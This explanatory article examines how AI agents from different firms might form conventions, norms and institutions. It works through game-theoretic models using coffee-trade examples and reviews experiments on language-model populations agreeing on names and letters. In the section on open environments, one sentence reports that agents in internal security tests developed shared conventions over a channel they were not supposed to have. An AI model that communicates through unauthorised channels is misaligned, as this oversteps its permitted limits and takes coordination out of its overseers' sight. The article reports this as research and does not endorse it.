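# Conventions and institutional authority among AI agents: formal models and evidence

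## What are conventions, norms, institutions and authority, and why might AI agents need them?

Conventions, social norms, institutions and authority help members of a group know what to expect of one another. Philosophers, economists and sociologists have mostly studied them among people, but the same questions arise for software that acts on someone's behalf. These questions have become practical as companies let their AI agents deal with those of other companies.

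Suppose a coffee roaster, an importer and a haulage firm each run such an agent. The three agents need a shared message format so they can read each other's messages. They need a queueing rule for busy hours, when many other firms' agents want the same loading slots. They also need a person or body whose ruling all three will act on when a delivery goes wrong. Within a single company, a manager could settle all of this, but these agents have different owners, so no one can dictate the answer.

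### What a language-model agent is

Most of the agents now in use for such work build on a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to produce text in reply to text. On its own, the model only produces text. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use "agent" only for a model with software around it that runs a loop. The model plans its next step, acts by calling a tool, observes the result and plans again. They call the software that runs the loop the harness, and the software that gives the model access to files, websites, memory and other tools the scaffold.

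Saying that an agent "plans" or "expects" something is shorthand for describing a pattern in its outputs. Such a pattern is enough for game theory, in which a player is anything that chooses among options and for which some outcomes count as better than others.

These agents differ from human employees in ways that matter for rules. An operator can start a thousand copies from one specification, so all of them may repeat the same misreading. An agent may also stop running when its task ends or return under a new identity, and Reid and colleagues point out that deterrents such as dismissal or liability do not apply to it.

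### Coordination and its several solutions

Reid and colleagues give an example in which a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent share an order record that lists coffee, a quantity of 18 and a delivery date of 03-07-2026. The buyer's agent reads this as 18 bags on 7 March, while the supplier's agent reads it as 18 crates on 3 July. The record is correctly formatted, so no error appears, and each agent acts on its own reading.

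The choice of date format alone makes a simple game. Each agent can put the day first or the month first. If both choose the same order, the coffee arrives and each firm gains 1; if they differ, each gets 0. Game theorists call these numbers payoffs. In the table, the roaster's payoff comes first and the importer's second.

| | Importer: day first | Importer: month first |
|---|---|---|
| **Roaster: day first** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
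| **Roaster: month first** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player's best response is the option that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which every player's choice is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by changing alone. Both agents putting the day first is an equilibrium, because an agent that switched alone would lower its payoff from 1 to 0. Both putting the month first is an equilibrium for the same reason. In a third equilibrium, each agent picks a format at random with equal probability. Neither can gain by changing, since either format would match the other agent's half the time. A coordination game is a game with several equilibria in which each player does best by matching what the others do.

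Either format is stable once it is in place, and the payoffs don't favour either one. The problem of equilibrium selection is to explain how players come to expect one equilibrium when several are possible.

Coordination can be hard even when the options have different payoffs. Suppose a richer format would be worth 10 to each firm if both adopted it. A firm that keeps the old format earns 7 whatever the other does, because its existing partners still read it, and a firm that moves alone gets 0. Both moving and both staying are equilibria. An agent that thinks the other will move with probability *p* expects 10*p* from moving and 7 from staying, so it should move only if *p* is at least 0.7. Two firms can therefore keep using the old format even though both prefer the new one. The firms' interests may also conflict. If each would rather the other did the rewriting, both still do better by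 matching than by not matching, but the firm that chooses the format benefits more.

People often manage to coordinate even when the payoffs don't favor any one option. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling reported asking students where and when they would meet a stranger in New York City if the two could not talk beforehand. Any place and time would work if both chose it. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. A focal point is an option that people choose because it stands out and because they expect others to choose it. Expectations about others can change what people choose. In *The Nature of Salience* (1994), Mehta, Starmer and Sugden asked people to name a year, and many gave the year of their birth. When payment depended on matching an unknown partner, most wrote 1990, the year of the experiment.

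A focal point works only if the same option stands out to all the players. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on the American rule that drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another copy on an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. A second kind of model described road scenes to the two copies, which had to clear a path. They failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. GPT-3.5 is long obsolete and the design almost guarantees a clash, so the figures can't be used to estimate how often present-day agents would collide. The experiment still shows that training that makes each agent reliable in its own country can make a mixed pair fail.

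Talking would have helped the agents coordinate. Hammond and colleagues note that agents with the same preferences can coordinate if one of them announces what it will do, since it has no reason to lie and the others have no reason to deviate. But in the coffee order, neither agent had any sign that there was something to ask about. Agents also have no time to exchange messages when they must decide in a fraction of a second.

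### Why repetition leaves too many answers

The queueing rule poses a different problem. Suppose two agents use a booking service that slows down under load. Each can wait its turn or flood the service with requests.

| | Agent B: wait | Agent B: flood |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent A: wait** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Agent A: flood** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A earns more by flooding, whether B waits (4 instead of 3) or floods (1 instead of 0). The same holds for B, so the only equilibrium is for both to flood, although both would be better off if both waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma. An agent that knows the rule in the date game wants to follow it, but here an agent gains by breaking the rule even when it knows the other will keep it.

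Waiting can become an equilibrium if the two agents keep meeting and each waits as long as the other has always waited, but floods forever after the first breach. If *d* is the probability, after each meeting, that there will be another, keeping the rule has an expected payoff of 3/(1 − *d*). Breaking it now yields 4 today and 1 at each later meeting, for an expected total of 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Keeping the rule is at least as good as breaking it when *d* is one third or more, so waiting is then an equilibrium.

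The general result is the folk theorem, so named because game theorists knew it before anyone published it. It applies to any average payoffs that the game can produce and that give each player more than the lowest payoff the others could hold it to. Under mild conditions, if the players care enough about the future, some equilibrium of the repeated game yields those payoffs.

Many arrangements are equilibria when the agents meet repeatedly. Both agents can flood forever, or they can take turns flooding. In another equilibrium, A always waits while B floods at every second meeting, which gives A an average of 1.5 and B 3.5. The same threat sustains this arrangement when the chance of another meeting is above roughly 77%, because A would get only 1 if it broke down. Repetition therefore gives the agents many solutions, some of them quite unfair, and a new coordination problem of working out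 which one they are playing and what counts as a breach. The threat also works only if an agent can recognise the one that flooded last time, so it does little to deter an agent that can return under another name.

### Five distinctions

A convention is a pattern of behavior that each member of a group follows because it expects the others to, though another pattern would have worked as well. For example, all the agents in the coffee trade might write dates with the day first. An agent that departed from this convention would disrupt its own deliveries, so the convention needs little enforcement. Game theorists add refinements such as common knowledge (everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on) and correlated equilibrium, in which players follow a shared signal, as drivers follow a traffic light.

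Members of a group maintain a social norm by how they react to those who follow or break it. Suppose the agents in the trade stop answering any agent that floods the booking service and continue dealing with those that wait. Waiting is then a norm among them. Conventions and norms overlap, since groups also come to punish departures from a convention, but norms matter most where an agent would otherwise gain by breaking the rule.

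An institution is a lasting system of rules, roles and procedures around which a group organises its behaviour. A trade registry would be an institution if it had one agent that admits members, another that hears complaints and a written procedure that outlasts both. *Social Institutions*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats conventions and norms as components of institutions but argues that a set of them is not enough to make one. It gives the example of driving on the left, using the word "Australia" for Australia and eating with chopsticks, which do not together form an institution because they lack structure. Structure here means roles whose tasks depend on one another, often with some roles ranked above others.

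Theorists disagree about what makes something an institution. The economists Andrew Schotter and Douglass North equate institutions with conventions or rules, so they must still explain what gives an institution its unity. The social theorist Jon Elster holds that institutions need formal sanctions. The encyclopedia entry gives a counterexample, a long-standing system of informal exchange between members of different societies that have no common law.

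The *Social Institutions* entry also separates what an institution consists of, such as the judges of a supreme court, from what keeps it in existence, such as citizens' acceptance of the court's authority. "Authority" has two senses. One is de facto authority, the ability to change what others do by what one says, whether or not one has a right to it. If a hobbyist's bot publishes a list of unreliable suppliers, and purchasing agents across the trade begin to skip every supplier on it, the bot has de facto authority even though no contract mentions the list. An importer's agent may then have reason to follow the list even if it is poor, because the agents it sells to follow it.

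Authority is legitimate when those subject to it have good reason to accept it. An arbitration agent would have a fair claim to legitimate authority if the three coffee firms had named it in their contract, if it gave reasons for its rulings and if a human panel could overturn them. But legitimacy does not ensure compliance, and the purchasing agents might still ignore the arbitrator and keep obeying the bot. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, similarly distinguishes an institution's effectiveness from its legitimacy. He argues that humans must keep authority over the purposes of groups of agents, and that this authority must be accountable to the people it affects.

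### Where agents of different organisations already meet

Reid and colleagues classify deployments by the least governance shared by any two interacting agents. Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent and can impose any rules it likes. Under federated governance, several organisations accept a common agreement or a platform's terms. Open environments have no shared authority, so common rules depend on voluntary adoption. The coffee firms would fall in the federated tier if they signed an agreement, and otherwise in the open one.

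After talking to online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, Reid and colleagues found in mid-2026 that systems of deliberately connected agents were still rare. In some of the deployments they describe, only one side uses an agent. Pactum's agents negotiate with suppliers for Walmart, for example, but people still answer for the suppliers. Other deployments come closer to agents dealing with each other. Large retailers run pricing systems that react to competitors' live prices many times a day, and customers' own agents have begun to contact service desks that companies built for human callers. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets cardholders authorise an agent to buy things, and the merchant and the banks can see that an agent made the purchase.

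Industry has also begun to settle on a message format. Google launched the Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, in April 2025 and later donated it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit host of shared software. Under A2A, an agent publishes a card that describes what it can do and how to reach it, and other agents read the card and send it work. IBM's rival protocol merged into A2A in August 2025. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), direct competitors back A2A because no single participant controls its governance. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that the number of supporting organisations rose from more than 50 to more than 150 in a year.

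Both foundations have an interest in the standard's success, and supporting a standard is easier for a firm than using it. Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, reported in November that only 5 of 22 AI firms used A2A. Even universal use would not fix the coffee order, because the problem with 03-07-2026 was its meaning. The Linux Foundation quotes a Cisco engineer who calls A2A a "syntactic layer", with richer semantics still to come.

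Agents in open environments have started to develop their own conventions. Reid and colleagues describe the AI Village, a long-running project in which agents built a public page where outside agents could contact them, and revised their rules of interaction after friction with those agents. Törnberg mentions that agents in OpenAI's internal security tests in July 2026 developed shared conventions over a channel they were not supposed to have. Such conventions can be hard to change once enough agents follow them. Reid and colleagues list as one risk of open environments that no central party has the standing to set rules for everyone. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* describes current governance as unequipped for such risks and calls for standard agent identities and registries as part of the remedy.

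More capable agents may still need conventions and institutions. Hammond and colleagues expect failures of pure coordination to shrink as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. They do not expect the same where interests diverge, since more capable agents may also be better at pursuing their own side's advantage. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a 2026 position paper by Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues, points out that agents already share codebases, public databases and computing power. It calls these artificial commons and argues that agents can deplete them even when each one behaves acceptably. In a small example from Reid and colleagues, a team of agents shares a daily allowance of paid requests to a service. Each agent draws on it freely for its own task, and the allowance runs out long before the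 day ends.

The position paper recommends testing models together with the institution they work under, rather than one model at a time. It discusses sanctions without calling for more punishment, and focuses on whether agents can tell what a sanction was for, whether it is legitimate and proportionate, and whether anyone can reverse it.

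## How does game theory define a convention?

The philosopher David Lewis gave the first rigorous account of convention in *Convention* (1969). He started from Schelling's coordination problems and asked when a group's solution to one of them counts as a convention, even if its members never agreed to anything. Earlier writers had often traced conventions to a spoken or unspoken agreement, but an agreement can't explain language, because people would already need a language to reach it.

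### Lewis's definition, clause by clause

Lewis considers a regularity *R* in how the members of a population behave in a situation that keeps recurring. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), he counts *R* as a convention if and only if five conditions hold whenever the situation arises, and the members have common knowledge that they hold:

1. Everyone follows *R*.
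2. Everyone expects all the others to follow *R*.
3. Everyone ranks the possible combinations of actions in roughly the same way.
4. Everyone wants *R* to be followed by all, as long as at most one member is departing from it.
5. Some other regularity *R′*, which nobody could follow together with *R*, would have the same support if at most one member departed from it.

The requirement that everyone conform excludes rules that people profess but rarely follow. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert thinks this requirement is too strict. She argues that a social circle might have a convention of sending thank-you notes after dinner parties even if few of its members still send them. Lewis's final definition allows occasional exceptions, but it would still exclude a custom that most people ignore.

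The definition requires people to have expectations about what others will do, which excludes coordination by luck. If a couple lose each other in a department store and both happen to wander to the second floor, they have not followed a convention. The definition also requires similar preferences, which excludes contests in which one side gains what the other loses.

In a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by changing only its own action. Condition 4 separates conventions from other Nash equilibria by requiring that each player also want the others to keep to their actions. The economist Robert Sugden objects that this rules out customs of possession. Suppose that whenever two people want the same item, the one already holding it fights for it and the other gives way. Neither gains by departing from the custom alone, so it is an equilibrium. But each would be happier if the other always gave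 way, so it isn't a convention in Lewis's sense.

The requirement of an alternative excludes eating and sleeping, which everyone does but no group could replace with something else. More oddly, it also excludes adopting a richer new data format in place of an old one. A firm that keeps the old format earns the same whatever its partner does, so keeping it fails condition 4. Adopting the new format then has no alternative of the required kind and fails condition 5. The philosopher Seumas Miller uses a game with this structure to argue that a convention doesn't need a conventional alternative. Tyler Burge, another philosopher, accepts that there must be an alternative but denies that people must know of it. He imagines an isolated society whose religion teaches that its language is the only possible one. The language is still conventional, although its speakers would deny it.

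### Common knowledge and reasons to believe

Everyone can know a fact without it being common knowledge. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student arrives at class knowing that the instructor will be late, but each may think that nobody else knows. The fact becomes common knowledge once a student announces it aloud.

Lewis did not count coordination as a convention if it rested on a mistake about the other party. Suppose two agents both put the day first in dates, and each believes the other does so because of a fixed setting and would never adjust. Each predicts the other's behavior correctly but is wrong about the reason, since both are trying to match. The same kind of mistake can occur one level up, in what each believes about the other's beliefs, so Lewis required common knowledge to rule it out at every level.

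But no finite mind can hold infinitely many beliefs, so Lewis referred instead to reasons to believe, which a person can have without drawing the conclusion. He later called the term "common knowledge" unfortunate, because what people have reason to believe may not be knowledge, or even true.

Cubitt and Sugden (2003), in *Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention*, reconstruct this part of the theory and argue that later game theorists overlooked it. Their central notion is indication. A state of affairs *A* indicates *x* to an agent if having reason to believe *A* would give the agent reason to believe *x*. For example, *A* might be a notice on a trade registry's public page, and *x* the proposition that agents in the trade will put the day first. Four conditions are enough to produce common reason to believe *x*:

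- If *A* holds, every agent has reason to believe that it holds.
- *A* indicates to every agent that all the others have reason to believe *A*.
- *A* indicates *x* to every agent.
- If *A* indicates something to one agent, all the others have reason to believe that it does.

The roaster's agent sees the notice and so has reason to expect the day first. It also has reason to believe that the importer's agent has seen the notice, and that the notice indicates the same thing to that agent. It therefore has reason to believe that the importer's agent has reason to expect the day first. The notice now indicates this conclusion too, so the same step yields the next level and every level after that, without either agent having to work through the series.

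These conditions also explain why a shared record may fail to coordinate two agents. Both parties to the coffee order could see the delivery date, and each could tell that the other saw it, but they read it as different days. Public information gives agents common reason to believe something only if they draw the same conclusion from it.

### The electronic mail game

In 1989, the economist Ariel Rubinstein published a game that tests how much common knowledge players need to coordinate. The version below uses the numbers in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* but is set in the coffee trade.

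The importer's agent directs a ship and the roaster's agent directs a lorry, and both must go to the same port. They normally use port A, which is open with probability 0.51. Only the importer's agent can see whether A is open. Each agent earns 2 if both use A when it is open, or if both use port B when A is closed. An agent that goes to B alone loses 4. In all other cases an agent earns 0.

When port A is closed, the importer's mail system automatically sends a message. Each message that arrives, including a confirmation, triggers a confirmation in reply. Every message has a 1% chance of being lost, and the exchange ends when one is. Each agent sees how many messages its own system has sent and then picks a port.

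1. If port A is open, the importer's agent sends nothing and picks A, since B can't earn it more.
2. Suppose the roaster's agent has received nothing. Either port A is open (probability 0.51), or it is closed and the message went missing (0.49 × 0.01 = 0.0049). The port is therefore about 99% likely to be open, with the ship on its way there. The roaster's agent expects at least 1.98 from A and at best −3.94 from B, so it picks A.
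3. Suppose the importer's agent has sent one message and received no confirmation. It knows that port A is closed. Either its message went missing (probability 0.01), or the message arrived and the confirmation went missing (0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099). So the chance that the roaster's agent has heard nothing, and will pick A, is 50.25%. Going to B therefore earns at best about −1, while A earns 0. The importer's agent picks A, although it knows the port is closed.
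4. Suppose the roaster's agent has received one message, confirmed it and heard nothing more. It is again slightly more likely that its own confirmation went missing than that the next reply did. In that case the importer's agent is in the position described in step 3 and picks A, so the roaster's agent does too.

The same reasoning applies after two confirmations, or fifty. Both agents go to a port even though both know it is closed, each knows that the other knows this, and so on through dozens of levels.

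The result depends on the payoffs. If an agent could gain 2 or lose 4 by going to B, it should go only if it thinks the other is at least two-thirds likely to do the same. With a message missing, it always puts that chance at just under a half. If an agent would lose only 1 by going to B alone, one message would be enough. The importer's agent could go to B without a confirmation and expect to gain about 0.5, provided the roaster's agent goes there whenever it gets the message.

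*Faulty Communication* finds that coordination still breaks down with more realistic timing, and with more than two players if they meet publicly but never all at once. This seems to support Lewis, since coordination fails without common knowledge. But people coordinate every day after a single confirmation, and Binmore (2008), in *Do Conventions Need to Be Common Knowledge?*, points out that in the standard formal theory almost nothing can become common knowledge in a large society. Taken literally, Lewis's requirement would mean that large societies have very few conventions.

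Most of the difficulty goes away when a mediator sends the messages. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"*, the mediator informs both players in the same way, and they can coordinate as long as messages rarely fail. Suppose the port authority sends each agent its own notice of a closure, and each notice has a 1% chance of going missing. An agent that receives one is 99% sure that the other did too. Going to B then earns 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 4 = 1.94 on average, compared with 0 for A. Both agents receive the notice in about 98% of closures, although the closure never becomes common knowledge. This is a reason not to make common knowledge a strict condition for convention. An agent needs enough confidence about what the others will do, and the amount it needs depends on what it could lose.

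That confidence also depends on who hears whom, as the political scientist Michael Chwe's model of collective action shows. Suppose each of three agents will adopt a new format only if at least one of the others does, and the third agent has learned this about the other two. If those two have also learned it about each other, all three adopt the format. If those two can't hear each other, each holds back in case the other would never adopt it. The third agent knows this and holds back too, even though it has learned the same facts about their conditions in both cases.

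### Correlated equilibrium

A shared signal can also help when the players' interests partly conflict, as when two firms must use the same contract template and each prefers its own. Game theorists call this game the battle of the sexes.

| | Importer: roaster's template | Importer: own template |
|---|---|---|
| **Roaster: own template** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Roaster: importer's template** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

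Always using the roaster's template is an equilibrium, and so is always using the importer's, but each favors one firm. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each firm randomizes independently. If the importer picks the roaster's template with probability *q*, the roaster expects 2*q* from its own template and 1 − *q* from the importer's. These are equal when *q* is 1/3. By symmetry, the roaster picks its own template with probability 2/3. The firms then agree on the roaster's template with probability 2/9 and on the importer's with probability 2/9, and fail to match the rest of the time. Each earns 2/9 × 2 + 2/9 × 1 = 2/3 on average. This is fair, but each firm earns less than the 1 it would get in the equilibrium that favors the other firm.

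If both firms watch the same coin toss and use the roaster's template on heads and the importer's on tails, they always match, and each earns ½ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5 on average. Neither firm gains by ignoring the coin alone, because it would get 0 whenever the templates differed.

Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, gives the general definition. A device picks a pair of actions (*j*, *k*) with probability *p*(*j*, *k*), then suggests *j* to player 1 and *k* to player 2. Each player sees only its own suggestion. If *u*(*j*, *k*) is player 1's payoff, the arrangement is a correlated equilibrium when, for every suggestion *j* and every alternative *q*,

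Σₖ *p*(*j*, *k*) × [*u*(*j*, *k*) − *u*(*q*, *k*)] ≥ 0,

and the matching condition holds for player 2. The sum runs over everything the device might have suggested to the other player. Whatever suggestion a player receives, it must do at least as well on average by following it as by doing something else, given that the other player follows its own. For the coin, the roaster's sum is ½ × (2 − 0) = 1 when the coin favors its own template and ½ × (1 − 0) = ½ when it favors the importer's, so the condition holds.

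Private suggestions can give players higher average payoffs than a public coin. In one of Aumann's examples, which could describe two drivers arriving at one loading bay, each player can yield or press on. If both yield, each gets 6. If only one yields, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. If both press on, each gets 0. A public coin that decides who yields gives each driver 4.5 on average. Suppose instead that a dispatcher picks one of three plans with equal probability: both yield, only the first yields, or only the second yields. The dispatcher then tells each driver only their own part. A driver told to yield knows that the other is equally likely to yield or press on, and so expects 4 from yielding and 3.5 from pressing on. A driver told to press on knows that the other will yield, and so gets 7 from pressing on and would get 6 from yielding. Both therefore obey, and each gets 5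 on average.

In a single round of the booking game, though, no signal can give the agents a reason to wait unless something else changes their payoffs. Flooding the service earns an agent 1 more than waiting whatever the other agent does, so the sum in Aumann's condition is negative for any device whose suggestions include waiting.

Aumann also proves that the players' actions form a correlated equilibrium if it is common knowledge that each player maximises its expected payoff given its information. The theorem assumes that the players start from the same probabilities and differ only in what they have since learned. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, stresses how much the result depends on this controversial assumption. The assumption is demanding for agents from different developers, because their training may give them different starting probabilities.

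### The signal as a convention or a norm

The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf (1995) uses Aumann's concept to widen Lewis's definition. In *Convention as correlated equilibrium*, he defines a convention as a correlated equilibrium in which every agent wants its intended action to be common knowledge. Stopping at a red light fits this definition because drivers want everyone to know what they will do. The dispatcher's scheme seems not to fit, because a lorry driver who knew that the other was going to yield would press on, leaving the yielding driver with a payoff of 2.

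In 1998 Vanderschraaf gave a broader definition, under which a convention is an equilibrium where anyone who deviates alone does strictly worse. It must also be common knowledge that everyone follows this equilibrium and would have followed a different one if their beliefs about each other had been different. By this definition, the dispatcher's scheme and Sugden's customs of possession are both conventions. The definition keeps the idea that a convention depends on mutual expectations but drops the idea that everyone wants everyone else to conform. Vanderschraaf grants that such definitions explain why a convention is stable, and that a theory of equilibrium selection is needed to explain how it emerges.

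The economist Herbert Gintis applied the same idea to social norms in *The Bounds of Reason* (2009) and *Social Norms as Choreography* (2010). He compares a norm to a choreographer that gives each person a part to play. In his account, the norm is the source of the signal, and the equilibrium is the pattern of behavior that results when people follow the signal. He argues that a shared culture supplies the common starting beliefs that Aumann's theorem needs. An institution can similarly coordinate punishment by signalling which acts everyone will treat as breaches.

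Gintis distinguishes two cases. If the choreographer has all the relevant information, people need only be willing to follow the norm when they lose nothing by doing so. If some information is private, a person can sometimes gain by departing from the norm undetected, so the norm works only if people are disposed to follow it even when they lose something by doing so. For example, if an official could take a bribe unnoticed, something other than the signal has to keep the official honest.

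### Bicchieri's conditional preferences

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's *The Grammar of Society* (2006) gives an account of where that willingness comes from. She reserves the term "social norm" for situations in which people's interests partly conflict. A rule is a social norm in a population if enough members know that it applies and prefer to follow it on two conditions. The first is an empirical expectation, the belief that enough others follow the rule. The second is a normative expectation, the belief that enough others think one ought to follow it, and may punish those who don't. Punishment is not essential, since some people follow a norm because they accept that the others' expectation is reasonable.

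When both conditions hold, the game changes because following the rule becomes more attractive. In the booking game, an agent whose partner waits gets 4 by flooding and 3 by waiting. Suppose that punishment or an aversion to breaking the norm now takes 2 off the payoff for flooding while the other waits.

| | Agent B: wait | Agent B: flood |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent A: wait** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Agent A: flood** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

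The norm turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, in which each agent does best by matching the other. It is an equilibrium for both agents to wait, and also for both to flood. The norm makes waiting possible but doesn't guarantee it, because an agent that expects the other to flood should still flood.

Bicchieri's definition also fits Gilbert's thank-you notes. Under her definition, a norm exists if enough people have the conditional preference, even if their expectations are currently too low for anyone to act on it. People would send notes if they thought others did. Lewis's definition requires conformity, so it doesn't cover a rule that no one currently follows.

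Bicchieri and Erte Xiao tested the two kinds of expectation in *Do the Right Thing: But Only If Others Do So* (2009). Participants divided money with a stranger after learning what earlier participants had done or thought people ought to do. When the two kinds of information conflicted, participants' choices followed their beliefs about what others did, and their beliefs about what others approved of made no significant further difference. So announcing a rule may achieve little while people can see others breaking it. Expectations and preferences are harder to establish in a language model than in a person, and some AI researchers define norms by behavior alone.

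### Are institutions rules or equilibria?

The main objection to all these accounts is that an equilibrium explains why a pattern persists but not why people treat it as a rule. When someone breaks a convention, others tend to say the person did something wrong, not just something unusual. Lewis expected this objection and argued that a person who breaks a convention acts against their own preferences and everyone else's, and so invites reproach. Gilbert replies that this shows only that conventions tend to become norms. Rational agents could satisfy all of Lewis's conditions without thinking that anyone ought to conform.

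North takes the opposite approach and identifies institutions with rules. *Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria* (Hindriks and Guala, 2014) points out that many rules have no effect. A French law of 1799 that banned women from wearing trousers was still in place in 2010, though nobody had tried to enforce it for a long time. On some North American highways the speed limit is 65 miles per hour, but the police mostly tolerate speeds up to about 75, and drivers keep to that. Rules alone can't explain why drivers follow the unwritten limit rather than the written one, but incentives can, since neither the drivers nor the police gain by behaving differently.

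But a definition based on incentives alone is too broad. Male speckled wood butterflies compete for patches of sunlight on the forest floor, and the one already in a patch almost always drives off the intruder. This is a correlated equilibrium in which prior occupation is the signal, and it closely resembles a human custom of first possession, yet nobody would say that butterflies have an institution of property. Hindriks and Guala attribute the difference to representation. The butterflies can respond only to the signal they evolved to use, while people can put a strategy into words, tie it to a new signal and adopt a different strategy.

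Hindriks and Guala conclude that institutions are rules in equilibrium. In their view, an institution solves a coordination problem through a shared signal, and its members represent the solution as a rule, such as "use the land if you occupied it first, and otherwise leave it alone". The rule both describes and prescribes behavior, and it remains in force because no one gains by being the only one to depart from it. Hindriks and Guala draw on the economists Avner Greif and Christopher Kingston, who see treating institutions as rules and treating them as equilibria as complementary approaches. Greif and Kingston argue that, since many patterns of behavior could sustain themselves, rules coordinate people by specifying which pattern to expect and by defining the categories that people act on.

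On this account, terms such as "property" are shorthand. Land is someone's property if they occupied it first, and if it is their property, they may use it. Together, these two statements require the same behavior as the original rule. Hindriks and Guala use this to answer the philosopher John Searle, who holds that institutions consist of a special kind of rule, "X counts as Y in context C". They argue that such rules are ordinary instructions with a new term added.

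Hodgson (2015) objects in *On defining institutions* that defining institutions is a different task from analysing them, and that behavior is usually a poor basis for a definition. In a later paper, Hindriks himself writes that no theory has fully dealt with both the rules and the regular behavior. The idea of rules in equilibrium explains how a rule guides people, and why they follow some rules and ignore others. It is less able to explain why breaking a rule seems wrong. Bicchieri's normative expectations explain this better, because they include beliefs about what others think one ought to do.

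Following a rule also requires people to agree on what it means in new cases. Cyril Hédoin addresses this problem in *Institutions, Rule-Following and Game Theory* (2017), drawing on Lewis and Ludwig Wittgenstein. He treats an institution as a game whose players share ways of reasoning about what to do, including a common understanding of their situation. Suppose the coffee firms' agents all follow the rule that the first to book a loading slot may use it. If a lorry breaks down on the way, the rule's wording doesn't settle whether the agent that booked the slot keeps it, and the payoffs may support either answer. The agents will coordinate only if they apply the rule to such cases in the same way.

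## Do populations of language models form conventions?

Lewis's definition does not explain how a group with no leader arrives at one of several equally good options. Researchers often study that process with the naming game, which the AI researcher Luc Steels introduced in 1995 and simplified with a group of physicists in 2006.

### The naming game

In the minimal naming game, agents try to agree on a name for one object. Each agent keeps a list of names, which starts empty, and these steps repeat:

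1. The program picks two agents at random, one as speaker and one as listener.
2. The speaker says a name chosen at random from its list. If the list is empty, it invents a name.
3. If the listener already has that name, both agents delete every other name from their lists.
4. If the listener doesn't have it, the listener adds it.

A short run with four agents might go as follows. The last four columns show each agent's list after the step.

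| Step | Speaker and listener | Name | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A to B | F (invented) | F | F | – | – |
| 2 | C to D | J (invented) | F | F | J | J |
| 3 | A to C | F | F | F | F, J | J |
| 4 | D to B | J | F | F, J | F, J | J |
| 5 | C to B | F | F | F | F | J |
| 6 | B to D | F | F | F | F | F, J |
| 7 | D to A | F | F | F | F | F |

Much of this outcome depended on chance at step 5, when C had both names and happened to say F. If C had said J, B, C and D would all have had only J. No agent sees the whole group, and the group gets no reward for agreeing.

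De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, describe three stages by which larger groups reach consensus. Agents first collect competing names, then their lists begin to overlap, and finally one name quickly displaces the rest. The number of interactions needed to reach consensus grows with the 3/2 power of the group's size. A group four times as large therefore needs eight times as many interactions, or twice as many per agent.

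De Nobili and colleagues also tested groups of 150 agents in which the listener, instead of checking its list for a name, relied on a small language model to answer yes or no to whether the name was there. At its most random setting, Llama 3.1 8B at first accepted about half of the names that weren't on the list, but its groups eventually agreed. Phi-3 tended to make the opposite mistake, and at its least random setting it failed to recognise about a quarter of the names it already had. Its agents collected more than 30 names each and had not agreed after 175,000 interactions.

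### Language models choose a letter

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), language models make the choices themselves. A program repeatedly picks two of 24 agents at random, and each of the two chooses one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they differ. Instead of keeping a list of names, each agent has a prompt containing its last five interactions, with both players' choices and the points, and an instruction to maximise its own total. The prompt describes a game between two players and doesn't mention a larger group.

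All 24 agents in a group ran on the same model. The experiment used Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models have since replaced all four.

Two agents choosing at random would match one time in ten. With every model, all the agents in a group ended up giving the same letter. Groups of the three newer models did so within about 360 interactions, or 30 per agent, and groups of Llama 2 took longer. Groups of 200 Llama 3 agents also converged, as did groups that could choose from all 26 letters.

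In a test of Llama 3.1 with only two letters, Q and M, individual agents repeated their first choice 99.4% of the time when it matched their partner's. After a mismatch, they switched to their partner's letter 97.3% of the time.

### A bias that single agents lack

Some letters became the convention far more often than others, even though the payoffs treat all letters alike. With the whole alphabet available, groups of Llama 3 agents settled on A, which single agents with no memory also strongly preferred. A was a focal point that these agents shared because they were copies of one model.

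Groups also developed preferences that single agents lacked. When the only options were Q and M, none of the models had a statistically significant preference on its first move. But all 40 groups of Llama 3 and all 40 of Llama 3.1 settled on M, as did 36 of 40 groups of Llama 2 and 26 of 40 groups of Claude. The result for Claude is weak evidence, because a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

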